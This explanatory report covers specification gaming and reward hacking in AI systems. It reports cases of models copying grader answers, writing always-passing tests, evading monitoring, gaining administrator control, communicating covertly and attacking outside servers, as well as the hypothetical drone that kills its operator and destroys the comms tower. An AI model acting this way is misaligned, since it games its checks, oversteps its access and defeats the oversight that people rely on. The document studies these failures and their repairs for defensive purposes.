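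Performance on the true objective fell with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the aim was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This kept the average speed high, but the stopped car made no progress. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have reported that the reward worked.

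The other four flawed rewards caused no such drop, so a flaw doesn't always lead to an exploit. Pan and colleagues didn't repair the rewards, but their result suggests that a repaired reward could pass tests with today's agent and fail with the next one, as the boat's bonus does once the boat can turn in 4 seconds.

### Gaming that carries over to new tasks

The boat exploited the game it had trained on, so repairing that game and training again could have stopped the behavior. Language models also game tasks they have never trained on. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models it evaluates receive no reward for their scores on its tests. METR takes their cheating on those tests as evidence that they learned to cheat during their developers' training, probably on similar tasks. Engineers may therefore have to fix the models' tendency to exploit loopholes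 as well as the loopholes themselves.

METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on one large set of tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it gamed about 30 percent, more than 43 times the rate. In the research tasks, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. METR also notes that these tasks may have been harder and that o3 had a different software setup for them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

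In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it said no every time. The AI steering the boat had no general knowledge of races and couldn't have answered such a question. METR concludes that older cases looked like a lack of understanding, but that this no longer explains the behavior of a model that can describe what was intended and still does something else.

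The simplest repair is to tell the model to stop. METR tried this on a task where o3 planned to game the score in 16 of 20 runs without such an instruction. In the results, which Rogero reproduces, o3 still planned to do so in 16 of 20 runs when METR added "Please do not cheat", 14 when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 19 when it asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, differences this small could easily be chance.

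The Anthropic experiment that CNAS cited, in which gaming led to deception and sabotage, dates from November 2025. Thaman (2026) writes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that the gaming began during reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tools. Anthropic tried to correct the model's behavior by training it on human feedback, a standard method. According to Rogero, this removed the deception and sabotage from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

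These results cast doubt on the bug explanation. If engineers closed the loophole in the coding tasks, further training would no longer reward the exploit. But the model might keep the wider behavior it had already learned, and engineers wouldn't discover this by checking only whether it still exploited those tasks.

Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming the reward is allowed. The model may still game it, but training reinforces following an instruction instead of defying one. Developers can also see which of their tasks have loopholes. Rogero reports that researchers don't understand well why this works, that others have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it as one layer of protection among several. The method leaves the exploit open, unlike the boat's bonus, but changes what the model learns from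 using it.

### Repairs that reduced gaming

Thaman gave 13 models from four companies multistep tasks that could be solved honestly or with shortcuts. One task was to search a long log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the contents of its folder, found a file meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman put that file out of reach, o3 solved the task honestly.

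Simple measures of this kind cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, from about 6.5 percent of runs to about 0.8 percent. The models completed just as many tasks as before. This is good evidence that engineers can close known exploits, and that closing them can make gaming rare on a fixed set of tasks. It also suggests that a model doesn't always find another exploit, at least when it can solve the task honestly.

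Changes to training can also reduce gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the effects of several changes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions, some of which gamed the task. When the researchers removed those examples, gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model still learned the task. Penalizing the model whenever it gamed a task also reduced gaming on programming problems outside its training, from 38 percent to 15 percent on one set and from 14 percent to 3 percent on another.

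*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a larger drop. After ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model gamed up to 49.8 percent of them. When the researchers added a training term that discouraged certain changes in the model's behavior, the rate was almost zero under all four instructions they tried. They didn't have to rewrite the reward or detect the exploits.

The rate counts only cases where the model submits a wrong solution with its own version of the test function, written to always pass. It doesn't include other tricks. However, the model kept most of its gains in accuracy on a separate set of correct tests, which makes it less likely that it had switched to a different trick.

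In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model starts gaming its objective, training changes its parameters in different directions than it does in runs without gaming. Their method allows only changes that resemble those from the runs without gaming. This follows the advice of Skalse and colleagues to limit the search when nobody can perfect the objective. On math problems, the method "delays shortcut exploitation", which is useful, but a model trained for longer might still learn the exploit.

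*Countdown-Code* acknowledges that all its repairs need some access to the true reward, or to a record of which attempts gamed the proxy. Researchers have that access for programming puzzles, where a full set of correct tests can show whether a program works. An engineer who had the true reward for every task wouldn't need a proxy. In practice, engineers may be able to check a small sample thoroughly and hope that the repair carries over to the rest, as the penalties partly did.

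*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, argues that patching individual behaviors isn't enough. It calls gaming "an inevitable consequence" of reducing many aims to one number, optimizing that number without limits and never updating the evaluation. It recommends more detailed rewards, limits on how far training can move a model, and evaluators that change as the model does. The advice is sensible, but the experiments don't show that gaming is inevitable. Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues wrote did no harm in their tests, and some changes to training have nearly eliminated particular kinds of gaming.

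### When gaming returns

A rate close to zero can be misleading. In Thaman's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed none of the standard tasks, yet CNAS reported that the same model occasionally altered the tests in other coding tasks. Thaman ran each model on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, for a total of 75 attempts. A model that games 2 percent of the time would show no exploits in 75 attempts about one time in five.

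Thaman also found that models with gaming rates near zero gamed more on harder versions of the tasks. Their training probably suppresses gaming only when they can find an honest solution. Testing a model on easy problems may therefore understate how often it will game difficult ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an extreme example in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Staff had accidentally set up a cybersecurity task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

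*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined gaming in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one of these, a model recorded sales at the end of a quarter and could meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. Every leading model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings.

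They also compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model always gamed more, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. A larger increase in coding fits the proxy explanation, since developers often use coding tasks for this kind of training. But part of the difference arose because some of the earlier models weren't skilled enough to game the more complicated tasks.

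Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found instructions more effective than METR did. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting them give up when they couldn't complete the task, substantially reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. A specific prohibition may work better than a general request not to cheat, although the two groups also tested different models on different tasks.

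The most direct evidence that an optimizer keeps searching after a repair comes from cases where engineers closed one route and watched what the system did next. In one of several cases Rogero describes, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the models tried to get around the block with other commands.

In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then revoked the access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models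 and tests, apparently to get the answers to a test.

Every patch in that story may have worked as intended, but a large software system has many other routes for the models to exploit. Rogero selected this vivid case, so it can't tell us how often repairs fail in this way. It is still evidence that competent engineers can close a real exploit and face the same behavior a few days later.

Gaming is still common enough to make measurements unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

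Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. A 2026 collection contains more than 3,000 examples of AI agents gaming their tasks outside the laboratory, from switching off a failing test to getting around a user's permissions and deleting files. Like the catalogs of evolved creatures, it has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Transluce, a research group, instead examined a set of real coding sessions. According to Rogero, nearly 2 percent contained severe cases of exaggerating success or evading monitoring.

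### More capable models

People often take the proxy explanation to predict that more capable models will game more often. Rogero finds mixed evidence for this. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On the impossible tests that NIST cited, more capable models also generally gamed more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On a third set, SpecBench, more capable models gamed less.

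AISI found no clear trend either. The five models it tested tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, had the highest rate. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect how often it cheats.

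This gives engineers more control than a simple version of the proxy explanation implies. If capability alone determined the rate of gaming, developers could lower it only by building weaker models. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less damage. A model that rarely breaks into another company's servers can do more harm than one that often spoils a test by copying an answer file, because the break-ins harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

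Lower rates may also mean that gaming has become harder to see, because penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it also favors exploits that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and fixing the scoring function, without punishing the model. This kind of repair also follows from the bug explanation, but METR's reason for it comes from the proxy explanation.

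The claim that no exploit remains is credible for a game like chess, where the score and the goal are the same, or for a program with so few possible behaviors that engineers can check them all. A language model that can write its own software and use the internet has too many possible behaviors to check.

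## Do examples from games tell us about weapons?

Nobody can check every behavior of a weapon that learns, so military readers have to reason from examples, and most of the well-known ones come from games. An example can help a reader judge whether a failure is possible, how it happens and how often to expect it, but it is much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The boat in CoastRunners circled for points, so an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to do that. Readers can also learn from the case how the failure happened, but not how often to expect one. Krakovna and colleagues had around 60 examples in 2020, but nobody knows how many comparable systems researchers had trained by then. The share that gamed their objectives would be one in ten if the total was 600, but only one in 10,000 if it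 was 600,000.

The explanation for the boat's behavior carries over from games to weapons. Like the boat, a program that learns to plan air strikes by earning points searches for behavior that scores well, so its buyer should ask what unwanted behavior might score well. A program that only labels photographs of vehicles has much less room to exploit its score, because it can only choose a label.

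### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a two-day conference on air combat held by the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) described his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under a heading about whether Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was already here.

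They wrote that in "one simulated test" a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites. The operator sometimes told it not to, Hamilton said, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to call off strikes.

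Hamilton had begun the story with "We were training it in simulation", so people had good reason to believe it. The War Zone, a military news site, first reported the test as real and later added the correction in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) describes a tweet that summarized the story in a few sentences without mentioning a simulation, although the attached screenshot did. In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, Tuquero (2023) checked an Instagram video that claimed one drone in training "had a mind of its own."

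On June 2 an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. She told reporters that Hamilton's comments were probably "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal" (Navy Times, 2023). The Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its website the same day. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

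Hamilton's explanation fits his words better than the spokesperson's does, because "We were training it" doesn't describe a hypothetical in any context. Full Fact could not find out who had come up with the thought experiment, or independently check which simulations the Air Force had run. The War Zone pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. But Hamilton, who led a test group at Eglin, also denied that the test happened, which leaves no evidence that it did. The chip factory that Arnold and Toner described in 2021 was also invented, but they labeled it as fiction.

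### When silencing the operator would pay

Hamilton said that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to realize that "this is a plausible outcome". He was partly right, because if a scoring rule is simple enough, people can work out which behavior it favors without a simulation. In this case, though, the answer depends on how the operator's decision controls the weapon, which the story leaves unclear.

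| How the drone's weapon works | What the drone gains by silencing the operator |
|---|---|
| It can fire whatever the operator decides, and disobedience costs no points | Nothing, because it can already strike every site |
| It can fire whatever the operator decides, but loses points for striking a site after a "no" | It avoids the penalty, because no "no" arrives |
| It can fire only after the operator says yes | Nothing, and it can no longer strike any site |
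| It can fire unless the operator says no | It can strike the sites that the operator would have refused |

Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go", which suggests the drone could fire only with approval. If so, it would have needed the operator's permission to kill the operator. The War Zone noticed a similar problem and asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters. It also asked why the programmers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of preventing them, for example by blocking the weapon from firing into a marked area.

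The story therefore describes a bad control system as well as a bad scoring rule. A buyer could remove the drone's incentive to silence its operator by requiring the operator to approve every shot, but an enemy could then stop the drone from firing by jamming the radio. Commanders who expect jamming have a reason to let the drone treat no reply as permission to fire, which is one of the two designs in which it can raise its score by silencing the operator.

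Working out the score also doesn't show that a drone would learn the behavior in training. A drone that learns purely by trial and error has to kill the operator at least once, by accident, before training can reinforce the behavior. The simulator must let missiles hit the operator, and the vetoes must stop when the operator dies. A programmer who wanted to train a drone to find missile sites would have little reason to build in either feature. Hamilton said the system "started realising" that the operator was in the way, which leaves out the accidental first killing and suggests the drone reasoned its way to the idea.

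### From the operator to the tower

The attack on the tower is the more instructive part of the story, because it comes only after somebody has tried to fix the scoring. Suppose the drone can fire unless the operator says no. It finds ten sites worth 10 points each (the figures are invented), and the operator refuses three. An obedient drone scores 70, while one that starts by killing the operator scores 100.

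The trainers now deduct 50 points for killing the operator. Killing the operator then scores 50, less than obeying, but destroying the tower still scores 100. If they deduct 50 points for the tower as well, the drone can fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach and score 100 again. Each penalty stops only the behavior it names, because the three refused sites are still worth 30 points to a drone that can't receive the operator's orders.

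A better repair is to award points only for sites that the operator has approved. The drone still scores 70 if it obeys, but it scores nothing if it silences the operator by any method, so it has a reason to keep the tower standing. The trainers don't have to think of the hill in advance. The repair resembles the change that stopped the boat's targets from reappearing, which worked better than a larger bonus for finishing.

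But the operator's approval is still a proxy for a good target. If the drone also reports how certain it is about each site, it might overstate its confidence, get two of the three refused sites approved, and score 90. The robot arm that only appeared to grasp won its judges' approval in a similar way.

The drone story is useful for teaching this kind of reasoning about a score, but it isn't evidence that repairs fail in practice, because the attack on the tower was imagined. In a real case, digital organisms got past two versions of Charles Ofria's test before a third version worked.

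### How defense experts responded

In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, retired general Jack Shanahan said he didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. He said that the department's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". This contradicts Hamilton less than it seems to, because Hamilton was talking about what a system might learn, and Shanahan mainly about what the military would field.

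Emelia Probasco of CSET said one of her first reactions was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". Her point would have held even if the story had been true, since testers can learn from a drone killing a simulated operator without anyone being hurt. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2018 primer and by then a Pentagon official, went further, writing that the thought experiment "should increase confidence" in the department because it was considering hazards before even running a simulation. One talk is weak evidence for that. The department could think of a failure and still have no way to catch it, and by Hamilton's account somebody outside the military had thought of this one.

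Paul Scharre said that surprises in reinforcement learning often come from an agent that takes its directions literally or finds a hack in its reward, and rarely from one that understands its situation and turns on its controller. This is a useful correction to the *Terminator* headlines, although killing the operator for points would also be a reward hack. Scharre's example was again the Tetris player, which he wrongly called a reinforcement learning bot.

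### A military simulation that did take place

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams' AI pilots in simulated F-16s. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, whose call sign was Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the point of view of the laboratory that built the simulator. They attribute the result to "quick kills at the merge", the moment when two approaching aircraft meet. Heron's AI flew straight at its opponent, firing its gun, and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

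Human pilots don't practice head-on gunshots. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander explains that training rules forbid them because the aircraft might collide. He considers the shot unlikely to hit even without the rule, because a pilot would have about three seconds to track the other aircraft and fire while also avoiding it.

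The simulator made the shot easier in several ways. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out its rules in a paper on Lockheed Martin's AI, which came second. The guns fired no shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet,

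damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

An aircraft does damage at a rate of 0.2 per second at 2,500 feet and 1 per second at 500 feet, five times as much. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose health: being in the opponent's cone and flying below 1,000 feet. They do not list collisions or debris. The Center for Public Integrity noted that in a real fight, a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine.

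Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, compared the simulated gun to a laser beam. A real gun takes more judgment because the pilot has to aim well ahead of a crossing target. If a shell travels 3,000 feet a second, it takes about 0.8 seconds to cover 2,500 feet, and a jet crossing its path at 500 miles an hour moves about 600 feet in that time. A jet coming straight at the gun barely moves sideways, so the laser-like gun probably helped less with head-on shots than with others.

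Perfect information may have helped more. The simulator gave each AI the exact position, speed and heading of both aircraft, more reliably than any real sensor could. Banger's headset displayed matching information, but he had to read it while flying. Benjamin Bell of Heron told viewers that when the AI lined up a shot, it had to determine that its path over the next three seconds would keep the opponent inside a one-degree cone (Aviation Today, 2020).

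When Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on different types of graphics chip, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. The differences built up over 50 decisions a second and sometimes changed who won. The researchers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real sensors make far larger errors, so an AI's record in a perfect simulator is a poor guide to how it would fight with noisy data, though this doesn't show that it would do worse on average.

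### Skill or exploitation

Heron would keep some of its advantages outside the simulator. The ban on head-on shots is a safety rule for training, and an enemy wouldn't have to follow it. A pilotless aircraft also has nobody aboard to fear a collision or black out in a tight turn. But Heron would lose the perfect information and the harmless wreckage. Measuring how much each advantage contributed would require running the same AI again with noisy sensors, real ballistics and debris. DARPA's later flights with a modified fighter don't answer the question, because the aircraft kept about 2,000 feet apart.

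Whether Heron's AI gamed its objective depends on what DARPA wanted. DARPA had asked whether an AI could learn this kind of combat at all, and the contest was a fair way to find out. But a military that wants a pilot for real aircraft also needs those aircraft to survive. According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator's score rewarded an AI for damage to the opponent and gave no points for keeping its own aircraft intact. In the final between the AIs, Heron shot down Lockheed's aircraft 16 times and lost its own 4 times. That easily wins a contest, but few air forces would accept losing one aircraft for every four they shoot down.

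Engineers could also steer an AI toward or away from head-on attacks. Lockheed's system switched between three sets of learned behavior. One was trained with a reward for getting behind the opponent, as human pilots try to do. For the other two, the team replaced that reward with one for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack head-on. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings while the team adjusted the rewards. The designers saw the head-on attacks and kept them, so it is hard to call them gaming.

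DeMay and colleagues warned that extra rewards based on expert knowledge often encourage behavior that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They instead trained their own AI pilots on gradually harder tasks and against earlier versions of the same AI. This avoids one source of gaming, but an AI trained that way can still exploit errors in the simulator.

Most commentators treated the result as skill, often with a caveat about the conditions. Justin Mock, a pilot who commentated for DARPA, praised the AI's "superhuman aiming ability" and said that it worked "in this specific scenario", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). C4ISRNET reported that Mock also said Heron's AI often made a mistake in basic maneuvers. The AI still won 5–0, and it may owe much of that win to its aim, which the simulated gun rewarded. The Center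 for Public Integrity wrote that computers can develop novel solutions and that people have to monitor them for unintended consequences.

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) presents the head-on shots as a military strength. He allows that people might consider them unfair, but replies that war isn't fair. He also writes that the AI learned the tactic on its own. Nobody scripted it, but the simulator's rules determined which shots scored points. In 2018, Scharre had used the boat and the Tetris player as examples of a weakness. The dogfighting AI did much the same thing as they did. It searched for whatever scored best and found something a person wouldn't have tried, which observers call a weakness or a strength depending on whether they like the result.

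Scharre gives the score as 15–0 instead of 5–0. The figure may come from the Navy commander's count of 15 valid uses of the gun by the AI and none by Banger. The larger number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A pilot with a 40 percent chance of winning each fight would lose five in a row about 8 percent of the time, but would almost never lose 15 in a row. Banger's failure to get a single valid shot does suggest a wide gap, and Lockheed's AI also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0, but these results cover very few pilots and only one simulator.

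Asked in The Cipher Brief how significant this contest was, Hamilton called it an important moment that "must be understood in the context of the demonstration". He should have given the same warning about the story he told in London.

### Incidents outside games

By the summer of 2026, military readers had examples involving real computers and no longer had to rely on games and invented drones. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and a model under test had tried to get into the AI Security Institute's own systems.

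The incidents show a plausible way for an AI system to discover a workaround, which Hamilton's story lacked. A drone that learned by trial and error would have to hit the operator by accident before it could learn to do so on purpose. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how computer systems work, so it can find a way around an obstacle that it never met in training. OpenAI's models found a new way of passing messages within days of the company's repairs, which is the nearest real counterpart to the communications tower in Hamilton's story.

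The two incidents had somewhat different causes. In Rogero's account, both the objective and the test setup were at fault in the OpenAI incident, because the models were apparently trying to get the answers to a test and the software around them had weaknesses they could use. The AI Security Institute traced its incident to a setup mistake that made the task impossible. That explains why the model couldn't succeed honestly, but not why it kept trying instead of giving up. The institute thinks training affects how often models cheat, which may partly explain the model's persistence.

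How relevant these incidents are to a military buyer depends on the product. An AI agent that uses a language model and other software to defend networks or draft plans closely resembles the systems involved. A missile that can only adjust its fins does not, so the boat is probably still the better guide for that kind of weapon. Neither incident shows how often military systems would game their objectives. To find out, a buyer would have to test the system on offer under conditions close to its intended use.
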